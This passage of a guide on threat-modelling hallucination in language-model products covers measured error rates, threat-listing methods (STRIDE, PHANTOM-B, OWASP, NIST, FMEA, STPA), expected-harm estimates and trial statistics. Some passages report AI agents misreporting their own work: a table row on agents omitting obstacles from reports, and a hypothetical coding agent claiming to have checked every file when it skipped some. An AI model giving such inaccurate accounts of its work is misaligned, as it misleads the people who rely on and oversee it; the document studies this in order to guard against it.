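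A model's own earlier mistakes can have the same effect. In the HalluHard conversations that required citations, the hallucination rate tended to rise from one turn to the next, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later. In coding conversations, the rate fell over time because users began with a broad request and then narrowed it to a single function, which left less room for invention.

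Vectara split its source texts into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates were generally higher for longer texts. Rates were also consistently higher for dense technical text than for simple prose. A team that tests its assistant on one-page complaints will learn little about how it handles a 60-page contract.

There is less evidence on how hallucination varies with language. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions in the voting study, which had collected 151,872 answers in total by late October. Spanish is one of the best-represented languages on the internet, so a team whose customers write in less common languages has more reason to test each one separately.

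More reasoning reduces hallucination up to a point. The table shows how the hallucination rate on HalluHard's legal questions changed with the effort setting, and how many different sources each model cited.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 920 |
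| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Switching reasoning on made a large difference to GPT-5.2. Raising the effort further had no consistent effect on GPT-5.2 and almost none on Opus 4.5. Some of the variation between GPT-5.2's low, medium and high settings may be chance, since the claims came from only 100 conversations. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer and more detailed answers at higher effort, which gives them more opportunities to be wrong. Opus 4.5 cited nearly 50% more sources at high effort than at low, with about the same share of unsupported claims, so its answers contained more errors in total. In Vectara's summaries, where the answer is already in the text, several models known for reasoning were among the weaker performers.

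Search reduces bad references proportionally more than it reduces claims that the cited source does not support. On HalluHard's research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from a search result, so they could find a paper and still have to guess what was in it. Fan and colleagues think GPT-5.2 improved less probably because it cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic pages that it could read.

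Search also didn't seem to reduce hallucination for GPT-5.2 on legal questions or for Opus 4.5 on coding. Their rates were two or three points higher with search, but differences that small could be chance. On voting questions, the weak point was the quality of the pages. Describing a test as "with search" is therefore too vague, and a team should find out whether the model could open the relevant documents and who wrote them.

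### Measured rates by task

The percentages in the table below have different denominators, so readers cannot use them to rank the tasks by difficulty. A team can use the table to find the test closest to its own product and see what that test leaves out.

| Task | Typical failure | Latest measured range | What the figure excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising supplied text | Adding or inferring something that the text does not contain | 3.3% of summaries for the best model, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro (Vectara, late 2025) | Refusals, and whether the added statement is true |
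| Supplying a missing reference | Inventing a paper, or naming a real one with invented co-authors | 10.2% to 98.4% of responses fabricated, depending on the model; 35.3% for models released in 2026 (Topaz and colleagues) | Web search, and whether a real paper supports the passage |
| Long professional conversations | Citing a real source for something it does not contain | 30% to 38% with search, 54% to 85% without (Fan and colleagues; average of claims in three subjects and responses in coding) | Claims without a citation, and whether an unsupported claim is true |
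| Public facts that change | Giving an outdated or wrong deadline, often from a poor web page | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics; from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude (Bot Mutiny) | Questions about candidates, and whether anyone acted on the answer |
| Agents' reports of their own work | Leaving out an obstacle that blocked the job | More frequent in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol than in GPT-6 Astra in two tests (OpenAI) | The extra instructions in Codex, which substantially reduce the omissions |

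## Listing what can go wrong before the design is fixed

Published error rates show where models tend to fail. Which of those failures would hurt a particular airline or hospital depends on what its people and programs do with the model's text, and a team has to work that out for itself. The following procedure needs little more than a whiteboard and people who know the work, so a team can use it before choosing a model or a database:

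1. Write down what the system is for and what it must never do.
2. Sketch how information moves through it, without naming products.
3. Mark every point where a person or a program acts on text that a model wrote.
4. At each point, ask what happens if the text is invented, outdated, attributed to the wrong source, incomplete, or wrong about what the system itself has done.
5. Note who would notice the error, and when.
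6. Write each threat that matters as a sentence in a fixed form.

### Purpose, limits and a sketch

The airline might write that its assistant answers questions about fares and arranges the refunds that the rules allow. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also recommends asking early which actions the system should never take, because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. A useful limit for the airline would be "The system must never pay a refund that the fare rules exclude", because the airline can enforce it outside the model and an auditor can check whether it held. "The assistant must never hallucinate" would not be a useful limit, because no current language model can meet it.

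Amazon Web Services' guide *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends a diagram that follows each request through to its response, with written assumptions about how people will use the system. At this stage, each box should describe a job, such as "find the fare rule", "write the reply", "decide on the refund" or "pay". The diagram should leave open whether a language model, a template or a person writes the reply.

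Microsoft warns that threat modelling works only if it describes the system as it really operates, not as the design documents present it. Before the system exists, the team can study the work it will take over. If they spent an hour with the airline's call-centre staff, they might find that the staff ignore the official fare page because it is always a week late, and rely on an email from the pricing department. An assistant that reads the official page would give outdated answers from its first day. The team should redo the sketch once a first version is running.

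### Where text turns into action

In the airline's sketch, a customer acts on the reply and a payment program acts on the refund request. Other uses of the model's text are easier to overlook. A staff member who takes over a conversation acts on the model's summary of it, and a manager may act on a daily report that the model wrote. If the model writes the search query that fetches the fare rules, the search software acts on that query, and a query for the wrong fare will bring back the wrong rule.

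The table applies the five questions to the first two points.

| What if the text is… | Reply that a customer reads | Refund request that a program carries out |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | A claim deadline that appears in no policy | A booking reference that the customer never gave |
| Outdated | Last year's deadline | The refund amount from before a rule change |
| Attributed to the wrong source | The rule for flexible fares, presented as the bereavement policy | An approval credited to an employee who never gave it |
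| Incomplete | The discount, without the condition that the customer must apply before travelling | The fare paid, without the part that the airline has already refunded |
| Wrong about what the system has done | "I have submitted your claim", when it has not | "First attempt", when an earlier attempt went through |

An incomplete answer belongs on the list even if it contains nothing false and so isn't strictly a hallucination. The customer who reads it will do the same thing as one who reads a false answer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition of the OWASP list also counts incomplete information as misinformation if it is credible enough to influence a decision.

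Asking who would notice a model's mistake often shows that the same mistake should be listed as two threats. If the model invents a booking reference that belongs to nobody, the payment program rejects it within seconds. If the reference happens to belong to another passenger, the payment goes through, and the airline may not find out until an auditor compares the accounts.

The team usually can't rely on the customer to notice a wrong answer, since readers in experiments were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sometimes nobody would notice, and the team should write that down.

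Five points and five questions make 25 combinations, and a large system will have many more. The team can drop a combination if nobody is likely to act on the error or if the loss would be trivial. It should keep the rest, even those that seem unlikely, until it has estimated how often they happen and how much harm they do.

### A sentence for each threat

AWS recommends a fixed sentence for every threat, which names the threat source, what that source needs, what it can do, the impact and the assets affected. Both of AWS's examples begin with "a threat actor with access to the public-facing application". A team could put a language model in that position and the grammar would still work, but the sentence has no place for the person who believes the output or for the moment when somebody finds out. A form that suits false output needs both:

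> When *condition*, the system states *false output*. *A person or program* acts on it by *action*, which causes *harm*. *Somebody* notices at *time* by *means*, or nobody does.

Here it is for three systems:

- An airline's assistant: When a customer asks about a fare whose rules the assistant has not received, the system states a claim deadline of 90 days instead of 30. The customer acts on it by waiting two months to claim, which costs them a refund of several hundred dollars. The claims department notices when it rejects the claim.
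- A hospital's record summariser: When a record contains an old medication list as well as the current one, the system states that the patient takes a blood thinner, which the patient stopped taking last year. A surgeon acts on it by postponing an operation, which delays treatment. A pharmacist notices the next day, provided that the pharmacist reads the record and not the summary.
- A coding agent: When a developer asks for a security review of a large program, the system states that it has checked every file, although it skipped some. The company acts on it by releasing the program, which exposes its users to a flaw in one of the skipped files. Nobody notices until someone exploits the flaw.

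A coding agent's false alarm is less dangerous than a false all-clear, which gives nobody a reason to look for the error. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes an assistant that reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist. The engineer on call wastes three hours looking for it, but the search exposes the error.

Each part of the sentence is also useful later. A tester can use the condition to decide what to set up, which for the hospital is a record with two medication lists. The design could include a check at the point where the named person or program acts. The last part shows how long the error can do damage before anyone stops it.

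### Aids for finding what the team forgot

A team working from its own sketch will miss things. Several published aids can help, but they treat hallucination very differently.

Developers have used STRIDE for more than 25 years to remember six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A wrong deadline in a model's output fits none of them well. Tampering is the closest because it also leaves a system with incorrect data, but tampering requires somebody to change the data.

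Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 to do the same job for the parts of a system that call a language model, while STRIDE still covers the whole system. The letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. For hallucination, the team asks about each model in the sketch, "What if the hallucinations exceed our hopes?" For over-reliance, it asks which decisions the model makes and what it controls. Separating the two is useful because a team can reduce one without changing the other.

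Shostack intends the letters as prompts, not categories. A team starts from the general word and looks for specific instances in its own system, and it needn't worry if a threat fits under two letters or none. For example, an agent's false report of its own work is a hallucination, but Shostack warns about it under non-explainability, where he notes that a model asked to account for its earlier work will make up something plausible.

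PHANTOM-B deliberately leaves out defences because they change faster than the threats. It is also brief, so a team that stops at its prompt for hallucination has only the word "hallucination" to work from. Shostack rates it low on both detail and effort in his own comparison of tools. He gives no test results and advises readers to try it and see.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's 2025 entry on misinformation gives examples of factual errors, unsupported claims, false impressions of expertise, and code that calls for unsafe or non-existent packages. In one scenario, which involves no attacker, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed, and the company loses in court.

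For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its members' votes with 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. It rose only to seventh in the final ranking, partly because the vote counted for three-quarters of the result.

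The comparison is imperfect because the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which don't record everything that goes wrong. OWASP also attributes the low count for prompt injection to companies' efforts to stop it, and the same reasoning would make a neglected threat look relatively common. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to rely on brainstorming. Security specialists who are asked what could go wrong will probably mention false output late or not at all, and working through the marked points one by one corrects for that.

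NIST's generative AI profile lists twelve risks, including confabulation. NIST warns that a confabulated summary of a patient's records could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment, and that the problem is particularly relevant to long, open-ended answers and to fields that require expertise. It lists over-reliance under a different risk, "Human-AI Configuration". In one suggested grouping, NIST puts confabulation among the technical risks and human-AI configuration among misuse by humans. A company that divides the list among departments could therefore make its engineers responsible for false statements and its training staff responsible for users who believe them, with nobody responsible for the whole threat. The profile dates from July 2024, and NIST says on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it is revising the framework on which the profile is based.

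Microsoft's guidance is the most explicit about accidents. It tells teams to identify what they want to protect, including users' trust and the correctness of answers, before considering attacks. It says harm can occur without malicious intent when users overestimate the system, use its output for something it wasn't meant for, or accept errors that the design makes hard to spot. It also reports that many teams find failures more likely in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries. A shorter Microsoft document, *Complete AI threat modeling*, also lists correct responses among the assets, but it then tells teams to map misuse "based on adversarial intent". A team that followed only this document could list correctness as an asset but consider only attackers as a threat to it.

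### Two methods from safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft and power stations have long had to plan for unintended failures. Two of their methods suit language models, in different ways.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as evaluating every component failure and predicting its impact. The team lists the components and the ways each can fail, then traces how each failure would affect the rest of the system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI and records each failure's typical causes, observable signals, and controls. It lists hallucination as a model failure, and unclear escalation paths and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) as human conditions that affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure.

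For the airline, one row might read:

| Component | Failure | Cause | Effect | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply writer | States a 90-day deadline | The fare rule was missing from its input | The customer claims too late | None until the claim arrives | Undecided |

The signal column makes FMEA useful for hallucination, because an empty cell there is hard to overlook. But FMEA starts from a list of components, which the team hasn't chosen yet at this stage. It can also miss failures that happen when every component works correctly. For example, the pricing department may keep old fare pages online for customers who bought tickets under the old rules. If one of those pages best matches a question from a customer with a new ticket, the search software correctly returns it, the model correctly repeats it, and the customer gets the old deadline.

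System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) deals with such cases. It grew out of safety researcher Nancy Leveson's account of accidents. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, most accidents in complex systems that depend on software begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. The analysis starts from losses and works back to the hazards that could lead to them. It then looks for unsafe control actions, which are decisions or commands that would cause a hazard in some situation, and for the constraints that would prevent them.

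*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) asks of every control action whether a hazard could arise in four situations. For the airline, the loss might be money that it or a customer shouldn't have lost, and the control action "approve a refund". The four situations then give:

- Not provided: the system turns down a valid claim because the model has misread the date of travel.
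- Provided when it causes a hazard: the system approves a claim on the strength of an invented rule.
- Provided at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the system pays before the check on the booking has finished.
- Provided for the wrong duration: this doesn't apply to a single payment, though it would to a fare that the system holds for a customer.

A team can easily forget the first of these if it thinks of hallucination only as saying too much. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a similar example, a check that suppresses a model's correct answers. Checks belong in the sketch too, since they can also cause harm.

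The airline can derive a constraint from the second situation: the system must not approve a refund until something other than the model's text has confirmed the rule. A database, a program or a person could confirm it, so the team can set this safety requirement before choosing an architecture. STPA also covers human decisions, so it can treat a reviewer who approves everything in the same way as a faulty program.

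The drawback of STPA is the work it takes. The frontier AI analysis has at least 24 control actions, and asking four questions about each means at least 96 questions before anyone looks for causes. A team with a simple question-answering assistant can probably manage with the marked points and the threat sentences. STPA is more clearly worth the effort when software acts on the model's text without a person in between.

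| Aid | How it covers hallucination | Best use before the design is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | No category fits | Finding attacks on the whole system |
| PHANTOM-B | One prompt for hallucination and another for over-reliance | A quick check for forgotten threats |
| OWASP list | An entry on misinformation, with examples and a case without an attacker | Comparing the team's list with real incidents |
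| NIST profile | One of twelve risks, with over-reliance under another | Agreeing definitions with auditors |
| Microsoft's 2026 guidance | Wrong output and over-reliance as accidents | Naming assets and limits |
| FMEA | A failure of the model, with causes and signals | A second pass, once the components are known |
| STPA | A possible cause of an unsafe action, even if nothing is broken | Systems that act automatically |

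### Trying an accident in an attack-path method

Many companies already have a method for assessing attacks and would prefer not to add another. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents a detailed method for assessing attacks, so it is a good test of whether such a method can also represent failures that involve no attacker.

One analysis covers a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. It uses diagrams called attack–defence trees, each with an attacker's goal at the top. In the first tree, the goal is unsafe or manipulated clinical guidance, and there are five ways to achieve it: prompt injection, badly managed sessions, manipulation of the software that coordinates tasks, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic. Each consists of preconditions, such as a stolen password, followed by the attack itself.

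The likelihood of each step comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether another user must act. Easier attacks get higher scores. Where an attacker has a choice, the tree uses the score of the easiest option, and a full path gets the score of its hardest stage. Prompt injection scores 3.89, the formula's maximum.

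Suppose a doctor asks an ordinary question and the assistant answers with the wrong dose. This harm, unsafe clinical guidance, fits at the top of the tree. But there is no precondition to write down, because nothing went wrong beforehand, and no attack step, because nobody is attacking. The error requires no privileges or special circumstances, so the formula also gives it 3.89, or 2.84 if the doctor's question counts as user interaction. That score is misleading because it would be the same whether the assistant was wrong in one answer out of ten or one in a million.

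The scoring of defences is also poorly suited to accidents. Multi-factor login reduces the exploitability of a hijacked account from 2.84 to 1.23, but it does nothing to prevent a wrong dose. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave the score unchanged for logging and alerts because these limit the damage of an attack without making it harder to carry out. For a hallucination, though, how soon somebody notices may matter most. In the prompt-injection case, human approval of high-impact actions is in the highest of four cost levels and does not improve the path's score beyond what hardening all the preconditions achieves. Yet approval by someone who knows the correct dose is one of the few measures on their list that could stop the error.

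The tree does include accidents at one point, under the coordinating software. There, "task mismanagement" may result from bugs and logic flaws as well as from manipulation, and can lead to inappropriate medical recommendations. But the tree places it after a step in which an attacker has already compromised the workflow, so it can't occur there without an attack.

These limits don't matter when the method is used to study attacks, and a hospital would still want it for prompt injection. The tree could even be adapted to hallucination by putting a loss at the top instead of an attacker's goal and giving the branches probabilities instead of effort. The result would be close to a fault tree, which safety engineers have used for decades. The likelihood scale can't be used for hallucination, because it rates an attacker's effort and there is no attacker. A company that wants a single risk register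 can record both attacks and hallucinations in it, as long as it doesn't rank them by the same exploitability score.

### Mistakes that show on the page

The most common sign of a weak list is probably a single entry, "hallucination", with "human review" or "use retrieval" next to it. Nobody can test that entry or tell when it has been dealt with, because it leaves out what the model might get wrong and who would act on the error. A reviewer can ask the team to rewrite it as threat sentences. The airline's assistant would need at least six, and retrieval would help with some, such as an invented deadline, but not with others, such as a false report that a claim has been submitted.

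Copied threats are harder to spot, because each line looks reasonable. One sign is a threat to something the system doesn't have, such as poisoned fine-tuning data in a product that calls another company's model and never trains it. Another is that the list would suit a different company just as well. If nothing in the airline's list is about fares, refunds or passengers, the people who wrote it didn't look at the sketch.

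A copied list also reflects the interests of whoever compiled the original. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews threats to systems built on language models. It covers 198 works, all of which propose attacks, defences or both. The search terms included "jailbreak", "backdoor" and "prompt injection" but not "hallucination". That is reasonable for a review of security research, but a team that used the review as a checklist would find very little about false output. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) is broader. Its fifteen kinds of failure include hallucination, contradictions and poor calibration, but it categorises them by where in the system they arise, not by who gets hurt. AWS is right that such collections help people think of threats. They work best after the team has made its own list, when it can go through each entry to check for threats it missed.

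The third mistake is to draw the sketch after choosing the architecture. The boxes then have product names on them, and the response to every threat is a setting on one of the boxes. Shostack's sample diagram shows a particular open model and the site it came from, which is reasonable for a system that exists. AWS advises teams to start from the builders' documentation, which saves time once that documentation exists. Before then, starting from such details commits the team to an architecture too early. A team whose sketch already shows a chatbot connected to a document database will discuss how to make the chatbot quote the fare policy more accurately. It is unlikely to ask whether customers with a bereavement claim need a chatbot at all, or just a link to the policy and a form. A reviewer can test for this mistake by asking which threat on the list, if it proved serious enough, would make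 the team remove a box.

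## Estimating how often it will happen and how much harm it will do

A list of threats doesn't show which of them are serious enough to change a design. For that, a team has to estimate how often each one will do harm and how bad the harm will be:

expected harm = number of answers × share that are false × escape rate × harm per case

Suppose an airline's assistant gives 100,000 answers a month and 2% of them, or 2,000, are false. If checks catch 60% of the false answers, the escape rate is 40%. If customers act on all the rest, they act on 800 false answers a month. The table splits these invented totals by type of question.

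| Type of question | Answers a month | False | Acted on | Harm per case | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and deadlines | 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 320 | C$400 | C$128,000 |
| Other fare rules | 40,000 | 800 (2%) | 320 | C$40 | C$12,800 |
| General information | 50,000 | 400 (0.8%) | 160 | C$2 | C$320 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 800 | C$176 on average | C$141,120 |

Refund questions make up a tenth of the traffic but cause 91% of the harm, which nobody could tell from the overall rate of 2%. An airline could remove most of the risk just by not letting the model answer these questions.

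The factors can also affect each other. Suppose a better model halves the number of false answers from 2,000 to 1,000, but eliminates only errors that the checks used to catch. The same 800 false answers still reach customers, so the escape rate rises from 40% to 80%. A team that changes the model therefore has to measure the escape rate again.

### How small errors add up

If each claim in a report has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a report of 30 claims contains at least one false claim is

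1 − (1 − 0.02)³⁰ ≈ 45%

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mostly mock consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. A note had about 29 sentences, so if the errors were independent, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one.

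Errors are rarely independent. If all 30 claims in a report come from one source that is wrong 2% of the time, then 2% of reports are entirely wrong and the rest have no errors. At the other extreme, if claims have the same 2% error rate but no report has more than one error, 60% of reports have exactly one. Both cases average 0.6 false claims per report, but the second is probably worse for a reader, since one false claim among 29 true ones is hard to spot.

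Errors can also cluster across customers. If the airline's 800 harmful answers are unrelated, the monthly total will usually stay between about 740 and 860. Suppose instead that they come from an average of two wrong facts a month, each of which misleads 400 customers before anyone notices. About one month in seven will then have no such facts, and another one in seven will have four or more, so the airline needs enough staff and money to handle months with at least 1,600 misled customers.

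Correlation between checks is more serious because it raises the average itself. A second copy of a model tends to repeat the first copy's errors, so the team should test any second check on the errors that the first check missed.

Even a different model is unlikely to be an independent check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. In most comparisons, averaging the answers barely reduced the shared error, whereas independent errors would have shrunk almost fourfold.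 More accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Grading severity

Harm per case is often the hardest factor to quantify, so a team can start by grading it. The most important criterion is whether anyone can undo the harm. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models regularly, treated hallucinations as routine but put harmful advice in a separate category. One participant had asked about sterilising lab specimens, and the model recommended using ethanol on live frogs. A user can correct that answer by asking again, but this won't undo the harm if they have already followed it.

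The number of people affected matters too. The risk matrix in the *Core Information Standard* from England's National Health Service (NHS) has five grades of harm, from minor to catastrophic. It rates a severe injury from which one patient should soon recover as "considerable", and the same injury to several patients as "major". It rates one death as "major" and several deaths as "catastrophic".

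The NHS grades leave out the delay before discovery, which affects both reversibility and numbers. A customer who learns the right refund deadline after a week can still claim, but one who learns it after two months can't. And if an assistant gives the wrong deadline to 40 customers a day and nobody notices for 60 days, it misleads 2,400 people. The airline could combine all this in a scale of its own:

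| Grade | Can anyone undo the harm? | When does somebody notice? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, easily | Almost at once | Wrong opening hours for a lounge |
| 2 | Yes, at some cost | In time to put it right | A wrong baggage allowance, after which the airline refunds the fee |
| 3 | No, but the loss is only money | After the deadline | A missed refund |
| 4 | No, and somebody may be hurt | Too late | A false assurance that a meal contains no nuts |

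An error moves up a grade if it can reach many people before anyone discovers it.

Turning grades into numbers requires weights, and these can decide the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives violations of an agent's rules a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so one severe violation counts as much as four slight ones. That range is too narrow for the airline, where a missed refund costs 200 times as much as a wrong answer to a general question. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice assistants, ranking 32 systems by severity-weighted risk gave a substantially different order from ranking them by accuracy, and some of the risk results changed with the weights. A team should try several sets of weights and distrust any conclusion that holds under only one.

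Experts will sometimes disagree about a grade, so the team needs a rule for settling disputes before the grading starts. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, a test of medical advice, counted an error as severe only if all three raters agreed. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) instead kept the more severe of two grades. Taking the more severe grade makes more sense early in a design, because a false alarm leads only to a discussion.

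### A cheap trial before choosing the architecture

The team can estimate the share of false answers before it builds anything. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 a note, so two readings of all 450 notes would cost about £4,500, not counting the senior clinicians who settled disagreements. An airline could run a smaller trial.

The airline should start its trial with real questions, for instance from call-centre records, sorted by the severity of a wrong answer. Questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm may be rare, so the airline should deliberately include more of them. If it tests 150 refund questions, 100 on other fare rules and 125 general ones, and finds 12, 2 and 1 false answers, the error rate is 15 in 375, or 4%. But refund questions make up 40% of the trial and only 10% of real traffic. Weighting each type by its real share gives 0.1 × 8% + 0.4 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.8% =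 2%, the rate in the first table.

The trial should include some questions where the right response is to abstain, such as one about a fare that never existed or one whose answer is missing from the documents. The airline should report the results for these questions separately, because they are probably rarer in real life than in the trial.

To compare architectures, the airline can test crude versions of each on the same questions, such as the model alone and the model with the right fare rule pasted in by hand. The pasted version shows the best that retrieval could do, because a real search will sometimes fetch the wrong page. If the model still misstates the deadline when given the right rule, better search software won't fix that error.

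The trial also needs a baseline, which is what would happen without the system. Wu and colleagues tested 20 models and four medical retrieval tools on cases based on real requests from doctors for a specialist's advice. The advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Asgari and colleagues found that notes written by clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. For the airline, the baseline is its call-centre staff answering the same questions.

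The graders must know the subject, and they shouldn't know which design produced an answer. They also need a list of what a complete answer contains. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, which are easy to overlook in an otherwise correct answer.

Each question should run several times, since a model may answer it correctly only sometimes. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with

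consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and they average the result over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, and four in five score 0.36. But five failures in five runs also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, similarly warn that methods based on a model's uncertainty miss the false answers that it gives every time. Only a grader who knows the right answer will catch those.

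Testing models on reworded questions also helps. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each case by changing details that didn't affect the right advice, and every model did worse on the variants.

### What 300 questions can show

A model that answers 300 independent questions without an error could still have a true error rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, after n questions without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 questions without an error, and fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

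Six errors in 300 is a rate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. With the escape rate fixed at 40%, the airline's formula gives a range of 280 to 1,720 customers a month. The first trial may rule out a bad design, but it can't give a precise forecast.

Many spreadsheets use the textbook interval p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the measured error rate. For six errors in 300, it gives 0.4% to 3.6%, and the upper limit is too low. For no errors, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never makes errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, ran simulations with 100 questions and found that these supposedly 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson for small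 pass/fail tests. For six errors in 300, Wilson gives 0.9% to 4.3%. The lower limit of 0.7% comes from the "exact" method, which tends to give intervals that are too wide, but its upper limit is also 4.3%, and the upper limit matters more for safety.

These calculations treat every question as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong if ten questions concern the same fare rule. A standard correction is

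effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of questions per topic and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors within a topic. With 300 questions on 30 fares and a correlation of 0.3, the trial is worth about 81 independent questions, so a clean run still allows a rate of about 3.7%. Repeated runs count as clusters too. Running 300 questions five times each is much less informative than testing 1,500 different questions.

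The airline needs a large trial to tell two good designs apart. If one design is wrong 2% of the time and the other 1%, the airline must test each on about 2,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking both designs the same questions may reduce that number. At this stage, the airline should look for large differences and choose the cheaper design when two do about equally well.

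### Impact or expected harm

People can disagree about which threat should come first even when they have good estimates. In guidance from February 2026, Microsoft rejects the traditional method of multiplying impact by likelihood. It argues that a behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a worldwide product, and that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood often creates false comfort. Microsoft would instead rank threats by impact and use likelihood to help decide the response. Rare but severe failures may then go to a person for review, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

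The argument about scale is a good objection to likelihood ratings that ignore volume. Asgari and colleagues, for example, rate the likelihood of errors that occur less than 1% of the time as "very low". At 100,000 answers a month, that could mean nearly 1,000 errors. The NHS matrix also gives the same score, 3 out of 5, to several deaths with a very low likelihood and to a minor upset that is almost certain. But the objection doesn't apply to the harm formula, which includes the number of answers.

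A team needs to estimate expected harm to compare designs. Suppose two designs could both give false assurance about nuts, but one would do so ten times as often. Ranking threats by impact would put this one first for both designs, so the airline would have no reason to prefer either. Nagaraja and Bahsi make a similar case about attacks, using scores that let a team compare sets of defences within a budget before the design is complete.

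The two rankings disagree about these invented threats to the airline's customers:

| Threat | How often somebody acts on it | Harm per case | Expected harm a month | Rank by impact | Rank by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baggage allowance | 400 times a month | C$100 | C$40,000 | 2 | 1 |
| False assurance about nuts that leads to a death | Once in 1,000 months | C$10 million | C$10,000 | 1 | 2 |

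Ranking the threats by expected harm puts baggage first, but only because someone guessed that a fatal error would happen once in 1,000 months. If fatal errors were five times as likely, the order would reverse. No trial could check the guess, which amounts to one fatal error in 100 million answers, because supporting it would take 300 million answers without one, or 250 years of the airline's traffic. Wu and colleagues also warn that reviewing a sample of cases can't reliably detect rare but severe failures. The difficulty of checking how often such failures happen seems a better reason than scale for giving them priority.

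The rankings can disagree in real data too. Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that standard, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions, so hallucinations were worse on average. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major errors, compared with 84 for hallucinations. A team that dealt only with hallucinations would leave more than three-quarters of the major errors in place.

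Several researchers combine the two approaches. Rabanser and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, but keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses such a limit as

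P(severity > τ) ≤ ε

where τ (tau) is the severity that the team refuses to exceed and ε (epsilon) is the largest probability of exceeding it that the team will accept. *LLM Harms* (2025) also suggests different thresholds for different settings, including zero tolerance for severe failures in critical uses.

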